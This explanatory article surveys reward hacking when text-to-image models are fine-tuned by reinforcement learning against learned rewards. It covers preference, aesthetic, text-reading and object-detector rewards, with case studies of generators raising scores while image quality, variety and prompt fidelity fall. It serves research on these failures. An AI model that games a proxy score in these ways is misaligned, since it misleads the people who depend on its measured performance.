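# Reward hacking when reinforcement learning fine-tunes text-to-image models against learned rewards

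## How a text-to-image model is trained on a learned reward

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of captioned images. Users want attractive pictures that match the prompt, including details such as the number of objects, but training on images from the web guarantees neither. Many developers therefore add a second stage of training, called reward fine-tuning, in which they score each generated picture and adjust the model's weights to raise the score. The score usually comes from another trained network, called a reward model.

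The reward score is only a proxy for what people want. Reward hacking, which many papers call reward overoptimization, occurs when the training score rises while the quality it stands for falls. The exploits that appear depend a good deal on how the generator builds an image and how training uses the score to update the generator's weights.

### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. During training, a program takes an image $x_0$ and mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

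$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until $x_T$ is almost entirely noise. Training adjusts the network to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, the step number and the prompt. Generation starts from pure noise $x_T$, uses the predicted noise to compute a slightly cleaner $x_{T-1}$, and repeats down to $x_0$. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that adds and removes noise in a compressed representation of the image and decodes the final result into pixels.

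Most samplers also use classifier-free guidance. They run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and multiply the difference between the two predictions by a number called the guidance scale to exaggerate it.

Flow matching, the approach behind newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, has the network predict a velocity instead of the noise. In the version that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, work with, time runs from 0 (an image $x_0$) to 1 (pure noise $x_1$), and a noised image lies on the straight line between them:

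$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0$$

If a pixel has value 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise, then halfway along the line it has value 0.2, and its velocity is −1.2. Going back half a unit of time from 0.2 at that velocity recovers 0.8, so one step would be enough with the true velocity. But the network receives only the 0.2, which many different pairs of image and noise could have produced, and its best prediction is an average of their velocities. Sampling therefore takes a series of small steps, 40 by default for the model that Liu and colleagues trained.

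Autoregressive generators instead treat an image as a sequence of discrete tokens and pick them one after another, much as a chatbot picks words. Janus-Pro is the most important example here because Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) ran their experiments on it in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. The versions in *Janus-Pro* (2025) build on language models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) describes how one transformer both interprets and generates images, with a separate encoder for each task. For reward training, the practical difference from diffusion models is that an autoregressive model assigns an explicit probability to every token, and so to the whole image. Many of the methods described below exist to work around the lack of such explicit probabilities in diffusion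 models.

### Where the score comes from

A preference reward is learned from human choices or ratings. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected choices through a web app. A user typed a prompt, got two images and picked the better one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. They trained on 583,747 of these comparisons. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt, which gave 136,892 pairs.

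Both groups then fitted a network that gives a number $s(c, y)$ to an image $y$ for a prompt $c$. Nobody had supplied such numbers, only choices, so a formula has to connect the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{s(c,y_1)}}{e^{s(c,y_1)} + e^{s(c,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(c,y_1) - s(c,y_2))}}$$

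If the network scores two images at 2.0 and 1.0, the formula predicts that people pick the first 73% of the time. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first image and 1.31 if they picked the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually past each other. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and no score on it means "good enough".

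Kirstain and colleagues trained the reward PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP, a network that turns texts and images into vectors in a shared space. The score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, times a learned constant. It matched users' choices on unseen prompts 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing (which exceeds 50% because ties earn partial credit). Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but note that the experts did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. On Xu and colleagues' own test set, ImageReward reached 65.1%, about the rate at which their annotators agreed with one another. These are respectable results for a matter of taste, but PickScore still orders roughly three pairs in ten differently from the person it is meant to predict, even before any generator is optimized against it.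 Some of the errors are also systematic. Compared with plain CLIP, PickScore often ranked the prettier image higher, at times at the expense of the prompt.

The LAION aesthetic predictor, another common preference reward, is simpler still. It is a linear model on CLIP's image vector, fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, and it does not use the prompt.

A content reward measures whether the things in the prompt are in the picture. For counting, Liu and colleagues run an object detector and compute

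$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects that the prompt asks for and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number that the detector finds. Three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For prompts about position or colour, a correct count earns part of the reward and a correct position or colour the rest. For text, a text reader transcribes the sign in the picture, and the reward is one minus the number of character edits needed to correct it, divided by the length of the requested text (and never below zero). A sign that reads BAKRY when the prompt asked for BAKERY earns 0.83. Nothing in these formulas depends on whether the giraffes have four legs each.

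Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, can do the same job less rigidly. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used one such model, LLaVA, to describe each generated picture. The reward was the similarity between the description and the original prompt.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning, in its most common form, makes outputs with high scores more probable and outputs with low scores less so. This requires the probability of an output, and for a whole image from a diffusion model that quantity is intractable. Earlier methods avoided the problem by fine-tuning the generator on its own pictures with extra weight on the good ones. Black and colleagues instead split the problem up, since the probability of a single denoising step is easy to compute. They describe denoising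 as a decision process:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(c, t, x_t)$.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy is the generator itself, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- The reward is zero at every step but the last, where it is $r(x_0, c)$, the score of the finished picture.

A standard diffusion sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian whose centre the network predicts. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a step is therefore the negative squared distance between that centre and the drawn point, divided by twice the variance. Training makes a step more probable by moving the predicted centre toward the drawn point.

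Their algorithm, denoising diffusion policy optimization or DDPO, alternates between making pictures and updating weights. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \rho_t \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is there because the pictures come from the weights at the start of the round, $p_{\text{old}}$, while the update applies to weights that have already moved a little. The correction becomes unreliable when the two drift far apart. DDPO therefore borrows a device from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and maximizes a clipped objective:

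$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

Here $A$, the advantage, is the reward after normalization, so that it is positive for pictures that beat some baseline and negative for the rest. Once a good picture's step is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as it was at the start of the round, the objective stops pushing. Black and colleagues needed a very small $\varepsilon$, 0.0001, with 256 pictures and four weight updates per round. The clip limits how far the generator moves in one round. It does not limit the total, because $p_{\text{old}}$ is refreshed every time, and many small permitted moves can add up to a large one. (Holding the generator near its starting point is the job of a separate cost, the KL penalty, which DDPO left out.)

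DDPO reached higher rewards for image compressibility, incompressibility and LAION aesthetics than the methods that reweight the generator's own pictures. It also led to exploits. For example, when prompts asked for a certain number of animals, some pictures had that number written in them instead.

### A group of images as the baseline

Whether a reward of 0.6 is good news depends on the prompt. PPO normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward, and counts only the surplus. DDPO made do with a running average for each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that solve mathematics problems, takes the baseline from the current batch instead. The generator makes $G$ outputs for the same prompt, and each one competes with the others:

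$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four images generated from one prompt get scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean score is 0.5. The squared deviations average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
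| 4 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.67 |

Training now makes the denoising steps that led to image 4 more probable and those that led to the other three less probable, with the strongest push against image 1. Scores of 0.82, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.90 would have produced the same four advantages, because the division removes the scale.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dropping the value model saves the memory of one large network but requires many more samples per prompt. Every step in generating an image gets the same advantage, whether it affects the layout of the scene or the fine detail. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) lists this as a weakness of the standard recipe. It also counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on GRPO to generate images, video, sound and other media.

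Flow-matching models need one more change before they can be trained this way. Their usual sampler is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the whole path to the image. GRPO compares the results of different choices, but here the only choice is the starting noise. The ratio $\rho_t$ is also hard to compute. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) point out in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* that a flow defines its probabilities only implicitly, through a differential equation, so computing them requires differentiating through the solver or using an approximation.

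The remedy in Flow-GRPO is to add fresh noise at every step:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t \sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

Sampling runs from noise to image, so $\Delta t$ is negative. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's current estimate of the noise in the picture. The formula removes slightly more of this noise than the deterministic sampler would, to offset the new noise $\epsilon$ that it adds. In theory, with small enough steps, the distribution of pictures at each time $t$ stays the same as under the deterministic sampler, but each step is now a draw from a Gaussian, so its probability is easy to compute. Liu and colleagues also cut sampling from 40 steps to 10 when generating training pictures, which made training more than four times faster, and returned to 40 steps for actual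 use.

### Two routes without a policy gradient

DDPO and GRPO treat the reward as a black box that returns a number. Many reward models are differentiable networks, however, so it is possible to calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score. Reward backpropagation passes this gradient back through the image and the denoising steps into the generator's weights. In reward feedback learning (ReFL), Xu and colleagues denoise without tracking gradients up to a randomly chosen late step (between the 30th and 40th of 40), jump from there to a predicted clean image, score it, and send the gradient back through that one jump. Direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), from Clark and colleagues, scores the finished image and can send the gradient back through all 50 steps. Using all 50 caused exploding gradients, and using only the last few steps, or even just one, worked better. Xu and colleagues,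 by contrast, found that training on the last step's gradient alone was very unstable. On the LAION aesthetic score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. (Clark and colleagues got their DDPO figures from its authors, because the original paper's results came from a buggy implementation.) The method needs a differentiable reward, which rules out rewards such as a count of character edits. Hong and colleagues also cite a hypothesis from earlier work that direct access to the reward's gradient makes hacking more likely.

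DiffusionNFT, from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, leaves the denoising steps alone and goes back to the ordinary training task of adding noise to an image and predicting the velocity. The generator makes a group of pictures for a prompt, and the algorithm turns each reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1 by subtracting the group mean, dividing by a normalizing constant, clipping to the range from −1 to 1 and rescaling. With a constant of 0.3, the four images above get 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. Each picture then receives fresh noise, and training minimizes

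$$r\,\lVert v^+ - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the true velocity for that picture and that noise. In the simplest setting, $v^+$ is the new model's prediction and $v^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old model's prediction, $2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta$. A picture with $r = 1$ pulls the new model toward itself. For a picture with $r = 0$, the mirror image has to fit, so the new model moves away by the same amount, and at $r = 0.5$ the two pulls cancel. The method works with any sampler, needs only the finished pictures and never computes a probability. Zheng and colleagues raised the score on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to test counts, colours and positions, from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, where Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 to reach 0.95. GenEval was also the training reward in that comparison, so the numbers measure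 how fast each method climbs and leave open what the pictures look like. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since carried the approach over to generators that predict an average velocity.

### What counts as reward hacking

Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that worsens performance on the true objective. When they trained Janus-Pro on an object detector's score, that score climbed steadily while separate measures of human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. This fits the definition, as far as automatic measures can establish. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason to expect this. A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and optimization leads the generator to produce images unlike those examples, for which a high score may not mean a good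 image.

Training can also break in ways that changing the reward model would not fix. The images may look as bad as those from reward hacking, but the score falls along with their quality. When Liu and colleagues injected too much noise into the sampler, image quality collapsed and the reward went to zero. Zheng and colleagues saw rewards collapse almost at once when they removed the $v^-$ term from DiffusionNFT. One of Black and colleagues' baseline methods deteriorated after the first round unless training used the same guidance as sampling, probably because each update threw the guidance scale out of calibration.

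Changes of style are harder to classify as reward hacking. Raising the guidance scale makes pictures less like real photographs, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, but users of Kirstain and colleagues' app usually picked images made at a scale of 9 over images made at 3, so a move away from realism is not necessarily a loss of quality. When Black and colleagues trained on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" with the LLaVA reward, nearly all the pictures drifted toward cartoons, although the reward was not designed to favor that style. They guess that dolphins on bikes may be mostly cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily. The second explanation would be a quirk of the reward, but even then the drift would be hacking only if people thought the cartoons were worse, which would depend on whether they wanted an illustration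 or a photograph.

Loss of variety does not fit the definition of reward hacking neatly. Clark and colleagues found that training on the aesthetic score improved the pictures at first, but the model then collapsed to producing near-copies of one high-scoring image. Any one of those copies might satisfy a user who never saw the others. Clark and colleagues still call this reward hacking, as do Liu and colleagues, who count a decline in diversity as well as a decline in quality. That seems right, because people who ask for several pictures want different ones, and a reward model that scores one image at a time cannot measure how similar they are.

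## What preference and aesthetic rewards teach the model

In 2023 Black and colleagues used DDPO to raise Stable Diffusion 1.4's score on the LAION aesthetic predictor. Each prompt contained only the name of one of 45 common animals. Training shifted the model's output from naturalistic pictures of these animals to artistic drawings of them. The mean score for 50 pictures of a wolf rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 images had been scored during training.

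A drawing is a fair response to the prompt "wolf", so the change of style is not a failure in itself, but nothing in the prompts called for it. Training on the 45 animals also changed how the model generates images in general, since the score rose for 38 animals that never appeared in training and, to a lesser degree, for everyday objects such as toasters and coffee cups. The published pictures show the run at its best, because Black and colleagues chose by hand the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate.

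### How a linear score can reward artwork

The LAION predictor computes a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's image vector $f(x)$:

$$s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b$$

Commonly used code for the predictor stacks several layers with no nonlinear function between them, so together they compute a single weighted sum. The weights $w$ come from fitting human ratings, and Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images were mostly artwork.

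Suppose people rated the paintings in such a collection 7 on average and the photographs 5. If CLIP's vector showed clearly whether an image was a painting but nothing about how well it was made, the best linear fit would predict 7 for every painting and 5 for every photograph. A clumsy watercolour would then score two points higher than a superb photograph. Real CLIP vectors carry more information than this, but a milder form of the same bias appears whenever the medium is easier to read from the vector than the quality.

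Because the sum is linear, a given change in the features adds the same amount to the score of any picture, whatever its quality or subject. The predictor never receives the prompt, so a picture's score is the same even if the user asked for a photograph. DDPO needs only a little natural variation to start making the pictures more painterly. Some of the wolves in a batch are slightly more painterly than others and score slightly higher, so training makes their denoising steps more probable, and the next batch is even more painterly.

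A single direction in CLIP's embedding space is enough to restyle an image. In a Twitter thread, RiversHaveWings (2021) described fitting a linear regression to the average ratings in AVA, a public set of rated photographs. This gave a direction that could raise the "aestheticness" of generated pictures, including variants of *The Starry Night*. The experiment supports the mechanism but does not show which styles the LAION predictor scores highest.

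Clark and colleagues provide better evidence of which images LAION's predictor scores highly. They left Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged and searched for the prompt wording that scored highest on the predictor. The best wording they found asked for a "stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal, with cinematic lighting. The predictor therefore gives high scores to painted animals even without reward training. The artwork among the top ratings is a likely cause, but this remains a conjecture. Testing it would require refitting the predictor on ratings balanced between art and photographs, then repeating the run. Alternatively, the raters may simply have found paintings more beautiful. In that case the score is right on average, and its flaw is that it ignores what the user asked for.

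There is reason to be careful with such explanations. The first version of the DDPO paper reported "stylized line drawings", and in a blog post Black and colleagues presented minimalist black-and-white drawings as showing what the predictor rates as more aesthetic. They conceded in a footnote that the score model was "not exactly… correct". The GitHub thread *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* (seashell123, 2023) gives the details. It began when a user could not reproduce the line drawings. The user's scores also started at 5.5, above the 5.1 at which the paper's curve ended.

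Kevin Black, the paper's first author, replied that the original runs had used chips that multiply numbers at reduced precision, and that the rounding errors had badly distorted CLIP's vectors. For one test image, the distorted and correct vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.8 (identical vectors have 1). The faulty scorer gave the ugliest meme about the same score as the most beautiful painting. Black promised to repeat the experiment. The paper's current version has artistic drawings where the first had line drawings, presumably because it uses the corrected scorer.

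So a change in the scorer's arithmetic probably changed the style that training produced, which supports the view that the scorer determines the style. But the line drawings, which came from rounding errors, had also looked like a plausible result of human taste.

### What HPSv2 and PickScore changed

Preference rewards that take the prompt into account should do better than this, but models can still overfit to them. Clark and colleagues tried PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), which were trained on annotators' choices between images from a wide range of generators. Both are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP network. With the same 45 animal prompts and the same starting noise, the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore led to different pictures. HPSv2 generally made them more colourful and less photorealistic. In larger runs on either preference reward, unselected samples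 lost variety and photorealism, and Clark and colleagues describe both models as overfit to their rewards.

Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 raised its score on the HPSv2 benchmark from 0.2695 to 0.3536. SDXL, a newer and much larger model, scores 0.2773, so the gain was nearly eleven times the original gap between the two models. The trained model also scored far above every ordinary generator in the comparison. Some of the gain may be real improvement, but HPSv2 was trained on pictures made by ordinary generators, so a score this far outside their range is weak evidence of what people would choose.

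Training on PickScore instead raised the HPSv2 score only to 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Some shortfall is expected, since optimizing a score directly raises it more than optimizing a related one. But the two rewards started from the same network and are meant to measure much the same thing, so much of the HPSv2 gain was probably specific to HPSv2. The results by prompt type support this. Training on HPSv2 raised the score by 0.089 for painting prompts but only 0.075 for photo prompts, while training on PickScore raised it slightly more for photos than for paintings.

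Clark and colleagues also trained a model on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. It followed some prompts better than the original model. For example, it almost always depicted "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original succeeded less than half the time. But it also generated elaborate pictures for prompts that asked for a simple drawing.

These patterns probably have different causes. The extra detail could come from the votes. If the more detailed image wins most comparisons, and prompts for simple drawings are rare, a network can predict nearly all the votes by scoring detail highly for every prompt. The shift toward strong colour under HPSv2 could also come from the votes, if annotators tended to pick the more vivid of two images. Clark and colleagues did not check the votes for either tendency, so both explanations are conjecture.

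A generator can lose variety even when the votes are unbiased. A reward that scores pictures one at a time gives the highest average to a generator that always makes the top-scoring picture. The problem is worse with the aesthetic predictor, because the same picture scores highest for both "cat" and "dog". Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this collapse by randomly switching off parts of the predictor during training, but the model collapsed even when they switched off 95%. They then added a reward for differences between the images in a batch, which made the images more varied but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

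A model can train on a preference reward for some time before its images get worse. Black and colleagues trained one model on ImageReward with four prompts and no KL penalty, and its images were still good after 20,000 had been scored. By 25,000, the LAION aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" had begun to drop, which they interpreted as the start of overoptimization. The drop is weak evidence on its own, because the LAION predictor tends to give artwork higher scores.

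### Preference-only training on newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and its reward models learned from fairly small sets of votes. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stronger generator and far more votes would solve the problem. They did this at Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where users choose between images without knowing which models made them. They trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about five million of these votes, covering more than 100 generators. They then used DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter flow-matching model, on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. One run used Arena's reward model as the preference reward, and another used PickScore.

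In both runs the reward kept rising, while picture quality soon levelled off and then fell. To measure quality, Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, compare each trained model's pictures with those of the original model on 1,000 other prompts. They showed Gemini each pair in both orders. A win rate of 0.5 means the trained model was as good as the original. They repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4 as judge and ran the same experiment on Ideogram-4, then the top open model on the leaderboard.

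| Original model | Preference reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Ideogram-4 | Arena | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Ideogram-4 | PickScore | 0.334 | 0.403 |

The Gemini figures are for the best of five checkpoints from each run, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts, so they are biased in the method's favor. Even so, none of the eight figures is clearly above 0.5. The 95% interval for the 0.507 runs from 0.480 to 0.533, and the one for GPT-5.4's 0.517 also includes 0.5. The two judges disagree about which reward was worse for FLUX.2-dev, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the table is not enough to rank the rewards. It does show that training on preference alone produced no clear improvement in any of the four cases and seriously damaged Ideogram-4.

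In the Ideogram-4 runs, Ban and colleagues combined the preference reward with a reward for text, because training had been harming the model's ability to write legible text. They also weighted the KL penalty ten times as heavily as they did for FLUX.2-dev. The model still lost roughly three comparisons in four under the Arena reward. This may be because Ideogram-4 was the better model to begin with, so it had less to gain in looks and just as much to lose in accuracy. But the two set-ups differ in too many ways to be sure.

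Ban and colleagues also had the judge rate separate aspects of the FLUX.2-dev pictures. With the Arena reward, ratings for looks stayed as high as the original model's or higher. Under both rewards, ratings for faithfulness to the prompt fell below the original model's and kept falling. The pictures gained generic decoration and lost things the user had requested.

Ban and colleagues blame the use of a single number to score every aspect of an image. In a Bradley–Terry model, a gain in one respect can offset a loss in another. Suppose richer lighting adds 0.8 to an image's score and a missing object subtracts 0.5. The richer image without the object then scores 0.3 higher than the plainer, complete image, which gives it a 57% chance of being preferred under the model's formula. That may accurately predict how people vote. But each FLUX.2-dev update compares 24 images of the same prompt, and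 images like the richer one get above-average rewards. Training makes them more common, so the next round starts from a model that leaves out objects more often.

The account fits the separate ratings for looks and faithfulness. It also fits a result on 791 prompts from a public benchmark, which Ban and colleagues describe as generally simpler than those of Arena's users. The preference-only model did a little better on these prompts, with a win rate of 0.527, as one would expect if there were fewer details to leave out. Neither result shows whether the fault began with the voters or the network. Voters may overlook a missing object when they compare two attractive pictures, or they may notice it and the network may fail to learn this from their votes.

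The judges here were vision-language models with a written list of criteria, the first of which was faithfulness to the prompt. Ban and colleagues did not enter the preference-only models on the live leaderboard, so Arena's voters might have judged those pictures more favorably than Gemini did. I would not expect voters to like missing objects, but the experiment does not rule it out.

### Garbled text and unwanted photorealism

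Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a version of FLUX.2-dev to find out which exploits remained in a model that already had some protection. They had trained it on the Arena votes together with two checklists, one for the requested content and one for unwanted additions (a later section covers this recipe). Two kinds of failure kept recurring. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as strings of nonsense letters on a napkin, and it drifted to photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. When a prompt requested the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original model kept to the style, but the trained model produced something closer to a photograph.

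Ban and colleagues attribute the garbled text to the reward model but did not test why it would reward it. Perhaps menus, labels and shop signs make a scene look rich and real, and voters give credit for them without reading the words. The reward model may also be better at detecting lettering than at recognizing that it is nonsense. The training set-up could have made this worse, because the model generated pictures at 512 by 512 pixels in only 10 steps, compared with 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 50 steps in the evaluation. Small letters may therefore have been too blurred for the reward model to check.

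FLUX.2 itself probably contributes to the gibberish as well. According to its official instructions for rewriting prompts, the model writes gibberish on objects such as signs and screens unless the prompt supplies the exact words. A reward for busier scenes would add more of these objects, and so more gibberish. This would help explain why the same recipe produced no obvious exploits on Ideogram-4, a model known for rendering text well, although the extra text reward in those runs may also have prevented them.

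The drift to photorealism is the more surprising exploit, because it runs opposite to the changes under the LAION predictor and HPSv2. Preference rewards evidently don't all push toward the same style. The difference may lie in which images people had to choose from. From April 2025 to June 2026, Arena's voters compared images from many different generators. If the stronger generators also tend to make more photographic images, photorealism predicts winning even when voters chose those images for their better composition or anatomy. A network fitted to the votes could learn to reward the photographic look itself. The checklist for requested content would only partly limit this drift, since it averages about 18 questions per prompt and style may account for just one of them.

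This too is conjecture, but Arena's existing votes could test it. The test would use prompts that ask for an illustration, and pairs in which one image is clearly more photographic. If voters usually picked the photographic image, the bias is in the votes. If they picked the illustration but the reward model scored the photographic image higher, the reward model learned a preference that the voters did not express.

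## What object, text and question-answering rewards teach the model

In the preference-only runs on FLUX.2-dev, pictures gained decoration and lost things that users requested. A content reward checks for those things directly, but it depends on only a few measurements of the image, so training can degrade everything else without lowering the score. Training can also raise the score by making the requested things easier for a program to recognize, which does not always improve the picture.

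### Lettering that crowds out the scene

The text reward that Liu and colleagues use depends only on how closely the text reader's transcription matches the requested words. One prompt in *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks for a jewelry store window with a display of sparkling pieces, soft lighting and a decal announcing "diamond sale". A picture with those two words and no jewelry would earn the maximum reward.

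Wang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, an open flow-matching model, as a comparison for their own method, GDRO. The average text score on 1,024 test prompts rose from 0.58 to 0.87 after 160 training steps and to 0.95 after 400. As the score rose, the lettering became larger, bolder and straighter, and other parts of the scene shrank or disappeared. In one picture, a map turned into a giant banner with no map features left.

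One of their examples suggests why. The original model drew the requested text at a slant, with mistakes. The model trained with GDRO corrected the text but kept the slant, and the text reader gave it only 0.50. The Flow-GRPO model produced large, level text that scored 1.0, but the rest of the picture lost detail. A person could read the text from both trained models. In this case, a model that already spelled the words correctly would have doubled its reward by straightening and enlarging them.

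Group-relative advantages make even small reading errors matter. Suppose four pictures of the same prompt all have correct spelling, but the text reader misreads one letter in eight on the smallest sign. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.875. After division by the standard deviation, the small sign has an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58 each. Training pushes hard against the small sign even though its spelling is correct. Some text rewards may favor big, plain letters more directly. The one in *VAR RL Done Right* (2026), for example, takes the text reader's confidence into account, so a word read correctly but with low confidence presumably earns less.

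Wang and colleagues showed 21 people 20 sets of four pictures, one from each of four models. For each set, participants chose the best picture for text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality, or declared a tie between the three trained models.

| Model (text score) | Text accuracy | Match with prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev (0.58) | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
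| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained models | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

People saw little difference in spelling between the trained models, even though one had a text score of 0.95 and the others 0.87. But when they compared quality, the later Flow-GRPO checkpoint won less than half as often as the earlier one and a quarter as often as the original model. Most of the last 0.08 points therefore probably came from making text easier for the scoring program to read.

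However, the study used only 20 prompts, which could be too few to detect a modest improvement in spelling. The two Flow-GRPO checkpoints may also have split votes, since their pictures have the same faults. Their combined share of votes for quality, 26%, is still below the original model's 33%, but their combined share for match with the prompt is almost equal to the original model's.

Wang and colleagues were testing a rival method, and they do not report whether their Flow-GRPO runs used a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, saw very little reward hacking with a well-tuned penalty and a clear loss of quality without one. So a text reward can make a model enlarge its letters, but this may not happen with Flow-GRPO at its best settings. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), which also proposes its own remedy, reports a similar trade-off on Stable Diffusion 3, where a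 text reward improved the match with the text but made the pictures less attractive.

Oversized letters are one way to damage a picture without lowering its text score. Wang and colleagues also trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse images, and in one picture the requested text became a watermark. When they loosened the constraint on their own method, the text score reached 0.85 within 100 steps and the text again looked right, but the images had stripes across them. All these runs used the same reward, so the training method must have affected which kind of damage appeared.

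A text reward can also fail to penalize unwanted text. Ban and colleagues added a text reward for Ideogram-4 that bases half its score on whether the exact requested words appear anywhere in the transcription, and a fifth on how many of the individual words appear. Nonsense letters elsewhere in the picture don't change either part. The reward also isn't applied to prompts that request no text. Both gaps make it less likely that the text reward was what kept gibberish out of Ideogram-4's pictures.

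### Objects on an empty background

GenEval's checker draws a box around each object it detects, classifies the object's colour and works out relative positions from the boxes. The prompts are similarly sparse, with "A photo of a laptop below a sports ball" a typical example. The reward doesn't depend on the setting, the lighting, the proportions of the objects or whether the picture looks like a photo.

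Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev on this reward, again with Flow-GRPO. As the GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.85, the images lost most of their fine detail. By 0.89 they looked almost like flat drawings, with badly proportioned objects on plain backgrounds.

The counting formula is one possible reason for the empty backgrounds. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector mistakes a distant tree for a fifth, the reward drops from 1 to 0.75. A background without trees removes that risk. Flat colours and clean outlines may also make objects easier to classify. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but one could easily do so by pasting the same objects onto plain and busy backgrounds and comparing the detector's errors.

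A similar effect may occur with vision-language models as well as object detectors. Black and colleagues suggested that their model's pictures drifted toward cartoons because LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily.

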